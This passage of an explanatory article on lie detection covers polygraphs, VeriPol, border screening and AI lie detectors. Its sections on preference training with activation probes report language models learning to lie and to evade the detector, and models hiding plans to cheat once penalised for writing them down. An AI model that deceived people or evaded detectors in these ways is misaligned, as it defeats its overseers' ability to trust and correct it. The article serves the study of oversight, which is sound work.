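| 80% | 20% | Anywhere from 20% to 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

All three settings have the same balanced accuracy, 0.80. Pawlick and colleagues prove that, when both kinds of wrong guess are equally bad, detectors tuned for high recall lead to mostly true statements, while those tuned for few false alarms lead to mostly false ones. More honesty doesn't help the opponent in this game, because he can learn as much from someone who lies 75% of the time as from someone who tells the truth 75% of the time. He does best when the detector's two error rates are equal.

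Without the detector, he would find the token half the time, so the detector helps him. But if the token were in one particular hand more than 75% of the time, he would do best to pick that hand every time, whatever she said, so the detector in the first row would be no use to him.

More surprisingly, the deceiver can gain from a better detector. Pawlick and colleagues apply their model to honeypots, decoy computers that a network's defender sets up to mislead attackers. The defender is the deceiver, and the attacker has the detector. If 10% of the computers are decoys and the detector is poor, the attacker ignores the detector and attacks every computer. With a better detector, he becomes more cautious and leaves some real computers alone. The defender gains more from this than she loses when he recognises a decoy.

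### Which cues survive?

In the guessing game, the player can choose whether to lie but can't make her lies harder to detect, whereas real liars often can. As with the rehearsed pause, a liar will leave a cue in place if removing it is more trouble than the lower risk of detection is worth.

Pawlick and colleagues mention that fake product reviews tend to lack concrete details, such as spatial information. A fake reviewer who knows this can easily invent some. Inventing details that match what real guests know about a hotel is harder, and changing the hotel's booking records is harder still. People who take polygraph tests can also try to influence their readings, so results from unprepared volunteers may not apply to someone who has prepared.

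Training can change which lies a language model tells, and some lies produce activations that a probe misclassifies as honest. Training could therefore help a model evade an activation probe, even though the model doesn't choose its activations as it chooses its words.

### Training a model with a lie detector

Developers often train chatbots on people's preferences between pairs of answers. If people unknowingly prefer lies to the truth, the chatbot may learn to lie. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested whether warnings from a lie detector would make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector.

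They used about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer says no. Only answers that contradicted the background information counted as deceptive. The experiment had three steps:

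1. The researchers trained an activation probe on 5% of the examples. Its AUROC was 0.993 on their main model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.
2. They used the probe to simulate people's preferences on most of the other examples. An undetected lie had a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. The higher the reward, the more likely an answer was to win the comparison. An undetected lie beat the truth about 73% of the time, and a detected one about 12% (the paper gives 5%, but its formula gives 12%).
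3. They trained the model on these preferences.

The researchers compared two methods for the last step. In off-policy training, the model learned only from the prepared answers. In on-policy training, it wrote several answers of its own to each question. A reward model trained to predict the preferences scored these answers, and training made the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model found a new kind of lie that scored well, it would learn to tell more lies of that kind.

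Cundy and Gleave describe three of the trained models in detail:

| Training | Recall of the detector used for the preferences | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 57% | 93% |
| On-policy | 95% | 8% |
| Off-policy | 82% | 15% |

Before this training, the model lied in about 22% of its answers. On-policy training generally produced lies in more than 85% of answers when the detector's recall was below about 70%. Off-policy training kept the rate under 25% at realistic levels of recall. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model trained on only one prepared pair per question can hardly learn which features of a lie fool the detector.

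Regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, also made a difference. The reference model here seldom lied. At a recall of about 70%, on-policy training with a strong penalty produced almost no lies, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a recall of about 90%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

The model that lied in 93% of its answers only partly fooled the detector. Nearly all its answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above honest answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies, but it would also have flagged more honest answers as lies.

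### Why a 57% chance of detection did not deter lying

Suppose that the detector caught every lie with the same probability *p*. A lie would then earn 2 with probability 1 − *p* and −1 with probability *p*, so its average reward would be

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*.

Telling the truth scores 1, so lying would score higher only if 2 − 3*p* is greater than 1, which means *p* must be below one third. At a recall of 57%, a lie would score 0.29 on average, so the model should have told the truth.

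This calculation is too optimistic because a detector catches some kinds of lies more often than others. Suppose that 80% of the lies in the data are blunt denials, which the detector always catches, and 20% are evasive answers, which it never catches. Its recall is 80%, and a randomly chosen lie earns −0.4 on average. But an evasive lie always earns 2, so a model that tells only evasive lies does better than an honest one. The detector's recall on that model's lies is zero, so a harsher penalty for detected lies wouldn't help. To deter lying, the detector must catch more than one third of each kind of lie the model can find.

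In the experiment, on-policy training switched from producing mostly lies to producing mostly honest answers at a detector recall of roughly 60–75%, about twice what the calculation suggests. Cundy and Gleave recommend a recall above 90%. At that level, their detector had a false positive rate of about 1%, compared with 0.1% at a recall of about 70%.

Even at a recall of 95%, undetected lies still earned a reward of 2. The model probably stayed honest because it had too little evidence of which lies would go undetected. Of the 58,500 examples used for the preferences, about 25,000 contained an undetected lie at a recall of 57%, but only about 2,900 did at 95%. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model the exact rewards instead of the preferences, on-policy training produced mostly lies up to a higher recall. High recall may therefore make the rewarded lies harder for the model to learn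 without removing their reward, and a model that needed fewer examples to learn might still find them.

Random checks by experts don't have this weakness, because a liar can't predict which answers they will check. The simple calculation then holds, but the experts have to check more than a third of all answers. In one of Cundy and Gleave's scenarios, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a cheaply trained detector catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. Training the detector and reviewing its flags takes about 18,000 expert checks. The same number of random checks would cover only 15% of the answers, and a lie would earn 2 − 3 × 0.15 = 1.55 on average. The detector therefore makes much better use of the experts' time, as long as the model doesn't learn to evade it.

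### Do larger models evade detectors more easily?

A follow-up by the same research group found the opposite. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector recall of 99% during training, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. (The researchers counted a lie as undetected if it passed a detector with a fixed, very high threshold, which misses more lies than one with a recall of 99%.)

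Model size had opposing effects. At moderate recall, larger reward models were better at identifying and rewarding undetected lies, as Cundy and Gleave had feared. However, the larger reference models already lied less, and regularisation kept the trained models close to them. The result might be different if training let the model change more.

The detector's accuracy also depended on its training data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probe on another collection of lies, its false positive rate on Alibaba's Qwen models was above 30% at a recall of 90%. A probe trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's truthful answers at high recall.

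### When does a detector keep its accuracy?

A detector is most likely to stay accurate if liars never learn from its verdicts. Cundy and Gleave recommend that developers keep an additional detector out of training and use it only to check the result. Even this detector could become unreliable if a developer kept retraining a model until the model passed, since that would select for lies the detector misses.

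If liars can learn from the verdicts, the detector has to catch most lies of every kind they could switch to, or use signs that liars would lose more by removing than they would gain by lying. With language models, developers can also limit the search for undetected lies through off-policy training or strong regularisation, but they have no such control over human liars.

Most of the tests of AI lie detectors described earlier did little to measure how well detectors work against a liar that adapts. Cooney and colleagues, who ran one of the broadest tests of 2026, did not test detectors under adversarial pressure, and they call training models to evade detectors an important next step. Their best detector, the judge that reads a model's written reasoning, may be vulnerable. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising a model for writing down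 plans to cheat taught it to hide those plans.

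## What accuracy can a deployed detector be expected to reach?

Suppose an AI system gives a million replies a day and one in 1,000 is a lie. Its operator checks every reply with a detector that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies, the corrected figures for the reply probe described earlier. Each day the detector flags 732 of the 1,000 lies and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest replies. Only about 7% of its flags are correct, and it misses 268 lies. If checking a flag takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take about 112 people working eight hours a day.

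Even this is probably optimistic, because the same probe had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52 on lies that models had learned in training. A detector with that balanced accuracy could catch 5% of lies and flag 1% of honest replies, in which case only 0.5% of its flags would be correct.

The operator can estimate precision by reviewing a sample of flagged replies, if the reviewers can recognise a lie by examining it closely. Recall is much harder to estimate because it requires looking for lies among the replies that passed. In the more favourable case, a reviewer would have to read about 3,700 of these to find one missed lie. An operator could therefore run a detector for months and know its precision well without knowing what share of the lies it catches.

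### Adding a second check

The operator could send every flagged reply to a second detector and act only if both flag it. Suppose the second one catches 80% of lies and flags 5% of honest replies. The result depends on whether it repeats the first detector's mistakes:

| | Lies flagged (of 1,000) | Honest replies flagged (of 999,000) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 732 | 9,990 | 7% |
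| Both, with independent errors | 586 | 500 | 54% |
| Both, if the second wrongly flags half of the first one's false alarms | 586 | 4,995 | 10% |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, precision rises to 54% and recall falls to 59%. In the last row, the second detector still flags only 5% of all honest replies, but it flags half of the honest replies that the first detector flagged. Among replies flagged by the first detector, the second is therefore only 1.6 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest reply, instead of 16 times.

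Detectors may also miss the same lies, which is better for recall. If the second detector caught every lie the first one caught, recall would stay at 73%, but precision would still be only about 13% because of the shared false alarms.

Detectors make the same mistakes when they rely on the same evidence. For example, the reply probe often flags harmless fiction, and another probe with similar training may do so too. A judge model that reads the conversation is probably a better second check, because it can detect that the user asked for a story. The operator can test this by running the second detector on about 200 of the first one's false alarms, which is enough to tell whether it repeats 5% of them or half.

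### Asking more questions

The operator could also ask the same speaker more questions and average the scores. Let *d* be the separation between liars and honest speakers on one answer, measured in standard deviations, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores of any two answers by the same speaker. If each speaker lies in every answer or in none, the separation after *n* answers is

*d* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)).

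As *n* grows, this approaches *d*/√*r* but never exceeds it. Averaging cancels out the part of a score that is particular to one answer, but not the part that comes from the speaker's own traits, such as a nervous temperament.

For *d* = 1, the separation and the AUROC grow as follows, assuming bell curves:

| Answers | Separation if *r* = 0.25 | AUROC if *r* = 0.25 | AUROC if answers are independent |
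|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 1.94 | 0.92 | Almost 1 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1 |

With a correlation of 0.25, ten answers give most of the possible improvement. Even unlimited questioning would do no better than the detector in the earlier bell-curve model, which also had a separation of 2. If one speaker in 1,000 is lying and the false positive rate is 1%, that detector catches 37% of the liars and its precision is 3.6%.

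An examiner can overcome this limit by separately measuring how much of the score comes from the speaker. If someone is nervous about everything, the examiner can record his reactions to harmless questions and subtract them. Polygraph examiners attempt something similar with comparison questions but, as described earlier, an innocent suspect may fear the question about the crime more than the comparison questions.

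### Which errors can each use tolerate?

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for AI lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among several, even if it responds to something that only accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that detectors will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a certain goal. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but that the weak hope remains plausible.

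The least demanding use is triage, where the detector only chooses which replies people will review. A team that can review 1,000 replies a day would find about one lie if it chose them at random. It would find about 68 if it chose from the first detector's flags, and about 540 if it chose from replies that both detectors flag, or 105 if the detectors share mistakes. Triage can therefore help even when most reviews find no lie. Missed lies are also tolerable, as long as nobody treats an unflagged reply as verified.

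An auditor may want to know whether something about the model has changed, without needing to identify any particular lie. If lies rose from 0.1% to 1% of replies, the first detector's daily flags would rise from about 10,700 to 17,200, far more than chance could explain. But the flags would rise just as much if the false positive rate went from 1% to 1.65%, for instance because more users had started asking for fiction. So the auditor has to review some of the new flags before drawing a conclusion.

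An accusation requires high precision because someone may lose a job or a court case over it. Even the two detectors with independent errors would be wrong in 46% of the cases they flagged. To reach 99% precision, the operator would need a third check, independent of the other two, that was about 85 times as likely to flag a lie as an honest reply. Missed lies matter less, since a prosecutor who lacks proof can decline to bring a case.

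Proving honesty requires high recall instead. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden goal. The model denies having one, and the detector classifies the denial as honest. The best detector in Cooney and colleagues' test of trained lies had a balanced accuracy of 0.82. If it is right 82% of the time about both lies and honest denials, the probability of a hidden goal falls from 50% to 18%. To support the 95% claim, the detector would have to be right 95% of the time on the kind of lie that this model would tell. An evaluator who started at 10% could make the claim after the test, since the probability would fall to about 2%, but most of her confidence would come from what she already believed.

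Cooney and colleagues nevertheless focus on the strong hope. They argue that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals in many situations to carry out a coherent plan undetected. Evaluators who see one harmful action may find it hard to tell whether it was a mistake that is unlikely to recur. Evidence that the model also held a harmful goal would be a stronger reason to expect more harm. But developers ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour whatever a model believes, and a model may have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it honestly. Even a perfect lie detector would miss that goal, so Cooney and colleagues think auditors should also look for harmful goals directly.

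### VeriPol

Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol in 2018 to identify false reports of robbery. The program looks for words and grammatical patterns that are more common in false reports. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025), it treats "lawyer" and "insurance" as signs of a false report, and references to a bus or a number plate as signs of a true one.

*Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector of false police reports developed using 1,122 reports from 2015, of which 588 were false. Its measured accuracy was more than 91%. An experienced officer spent two years classifying the reports, and the researchers left out many that were hard to classify, so the 91% applies to relatively clear cases.

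It also applies to a collection in which about half of the reports are false. Police had proved only 3.98% of the 2015 robbery reports false, but 81% of the cases were still open, so the true share could be much higher. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues cite the most successful police department, which found about 57% of its reports false. If VeriPol correctly classifies 91% of false reports and 91% of true ones, its precision is 93% when 57% of reports are false but only 30% when 4% are. University of Valencia researchers criticised the 57% estimate in a 2024 report.

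The police tested VeriPol in Málaga and Murcia in June 2017. In 83.54% of the reports it flagged, the complainant later confessed to lying. Scientific American reports that in one week the police found 25 false robberies in Murcia and 39 in Málaga, compared with 3 and 12 for June in earlier years.

These results suggest that the flags were useful, but relying on confessions has the same weakness here as in polygraph studies. A flag may lead officers to question the complainant harder, and the confession rate leaves out the false reports that VeriPol did not flag.

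The results from later use are harder to interpret. In 2019 the police analysed 49,702 reports with VeriPol and concluded, partly by other means, that 2,338 (4.7%) were false. In 2022 they analysed only 3,762 and found 511 (13.6%) false. These figures don't include how many reports VeriPol flagged, so we can't calculate its precision from them. Two years after VeriPol was introduced, AlgorithmWatch reported in *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* that it was still unclear whether the program worked as intended.

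The Valencia researchers also noted that VeriPol never analysed the complainant's own words, because an officer writes the report. VeriPol may have partly learned how officers write when they doubt a story. The police stopped using it in October 2024. Spain's Interior Ministry told Civio that they stopped because VeriPol lacked validity in judicial proceedings. That would matter less for triage than for an accusation.

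### Polygraph Next and border trials

The US Department of Defense wants to build a new polygraph for vetting staff and detecting insider threats. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the programme, called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next, would cost $30.3 million over five years. Congress has not yet approved the request. The plan includes contactless sensors that take bodily readings and software that scores them. In 2023 the department chose two companies to build prototypes. One says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, while the other tracks head movement, skin temperature and facial pore activity.

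The role of AI in the programme is unclear. According to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026), the agency in charge now says its active research uses no large language models and no analysis of voices or facial expressions. In July, a Pentagon official had praised AI analysis of deception and said the models were trained mainly on laboratory studies with volunteers. The agency did not address other models, described in its own slides, that are meant to find deceptive patterns in language.

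One of those slides sets a goal of 75% accuracy for interpreting an interviewee's feelings, not for detecting lies. The agency has published no evidence that machine learning can overcome the polygraph's underlying limits, as Digital Trends notes. Contactless sensors might make readings more consistent, and automatic scoring might remove some differences between examiners. Neither would help with an honest employee whose heart races when someone asks whether he is a spy.

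The American Polygraph Association claims that existing polygraphs are 80–94% accurate. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l'IA* warns that at such rates, testing the Pentagon's 2.8 million employees could lead to tens of thousands of false accusations. Testing all of them would produce nearly 168,000 false accusations even if the false positive rate were only 6%.

Border screening has the same problem, since most travellers have nothing to hide. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, which included Silent Talker, a system that calculated a deception score from video. Clubic reports that both have disappeared. A US system called AVATAR also quietly disappeared, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026). Projects end for many reasons, so these disappearances are only weak evidence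 that the technology failed.

EyeDetect analyses pupil size and eye movements while people answer questions on a screen. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports mixed results from a 2022 trial at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The government then commissioned its own scoring algorithm and planned another trial with questions relevant to the Texas-Mexico border. As of 2025, US policy did not explicitly authorise using such scores in security clearance decisions.

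### How people use a detector's verdict

The accuracy of a deployed system also depends on what people do with the detector's verdicts. von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, using statements about weekend plans. Each of 768 people wrote one true and one false statement, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false one. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to distinguish the true statements from the false ones. It was right 66.86% of the time, recognising 80.78% of the false statements but only 52.94% of the true ones.

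Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation would cost the writer £2, and they earned £0.50 for a correct judgment. Those without the classifier were right 46.47% of the time and accused 19.22% of the writers. Those shown its prediction accused 30.39%. In a group that could buy the prediction for £0.05, just under a third bought it, and the whole group accused 31.76%.

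Most of this increase came from people who bought a prediction. They accused 58.13% of writers, and 84.91% of those whose statement the classifier had labeled a lie. People who saw the prediction without asking for it accused only 40.18% of the writers whose statement was labeled a lie.

Receiving the prediction seems to have caused most of the difference in accusation rates. To check whether the buyers were just more suspicious people, the researchers offered another group the same choice but withheld the prediction from everyone who asked for it. Those people accused only 28.05% of writers.

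More accusations need not mean more false ones. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of accusations:

| | Liars accused (of 255) | Honest writers accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 40 | 58 |
| Everyone saw a prediction | 94 | 61 |
| People could buy a prediction | 83 | 79 |

When everyone saw a prediction, people accused more than twice as many liars and hardly any more of the honest writers. Their accuracy rose to 56.47%, still well below the classifier's. When people could buy predictions, they accused more of the honest writers as well, and accuracy was only 50.78%, which is consistent with chance. Because the groups are small, the difference between 61 and 79 could be partly due to luck.

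The classifier would be much more harmful where lies are rare. It flags 47% of honest statements as lies, so if one statement in ten were a lie, only about 16% of the statements it flagged would be lies. Someone who followed its verdicts as readily as the buyers did would mostly accuse honest people.

### Should organisations use imperfect detectors?

One argument for doing so is deterrence. Spanish police representatives told VeriPol's developers that fewer people would file false reports if they knew about the program. A detector doesn't have to work to deter lying. The Federation of American Scientists quotes a report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. In it, JASON dismissed voice stress analysis as useless and joked that a foil-covered cardboard box would be cheaper and could still make people more truthful if they believed it detected lies.

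But a useless detector deters lying only as long as people believe it works. With a working detector, the incentive to be honest depends on how much more often it flags liars than honest speakers. That gap is 72 percentage points for the detector in the million-reply example and 34 for the classifier in the accusation experiment. If an organisation punishes people for every flag, honesty protects them less as the false positive rate rises. Liars may also change how they lie in response.

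A better argument is that detectors can direct scarce attention, as in triage, and add to other evidence. Suppose an investigator already has reasons to think a particular reply has a 10% chance of being a lie. A flag from the first detector would raise this to about 89%, if the detector's errors are unrelated to those reasons. The same flag on a randomly chosen reply gives a probability of only 7%. A detector that is too weak to screen everyone may therefore still be useful in a specific investigation. JASON made a similar distinction for the polygraph, finding it well above chance for questions about a specific incident but not useful for screening.

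All this assumes that people treat a flag as one piece of evidence. Critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who handles security clearance cases, told Military Times that a polygraph only records bodily reactions, which a person then interprets, whereas an AI system would give the examiner an opinion. The examiner might then stop forming their own.

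Human review also helps less than it seems to if reviewers have only their impressions to go on. Suppose they judged flagged replies as well as people judge strangers, recognising 47% of lies and accusing 39% of honest speakers. Precision in the million-reply example would rise only from 7% to 8%, and recall would fall from 73% to 34%. Reviewers need independent evidence, such as a log of what the system did or a document that contradicts the reply.

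A false accusation can severely harm a person. George Maschke had held a US security clearance for more than 11 years when he applied to become an FBI agent. He told Undark that he answered truthfully in his 1995 polygraph test, but the examiner concluded that he was deceptive about classified information and foreign contacts. He says the result ruined his career prospects. If he was telling the truth, the FBI had no obvious way to find out, because rejected applicants never get the chance to show that they are trustworthy in the job.
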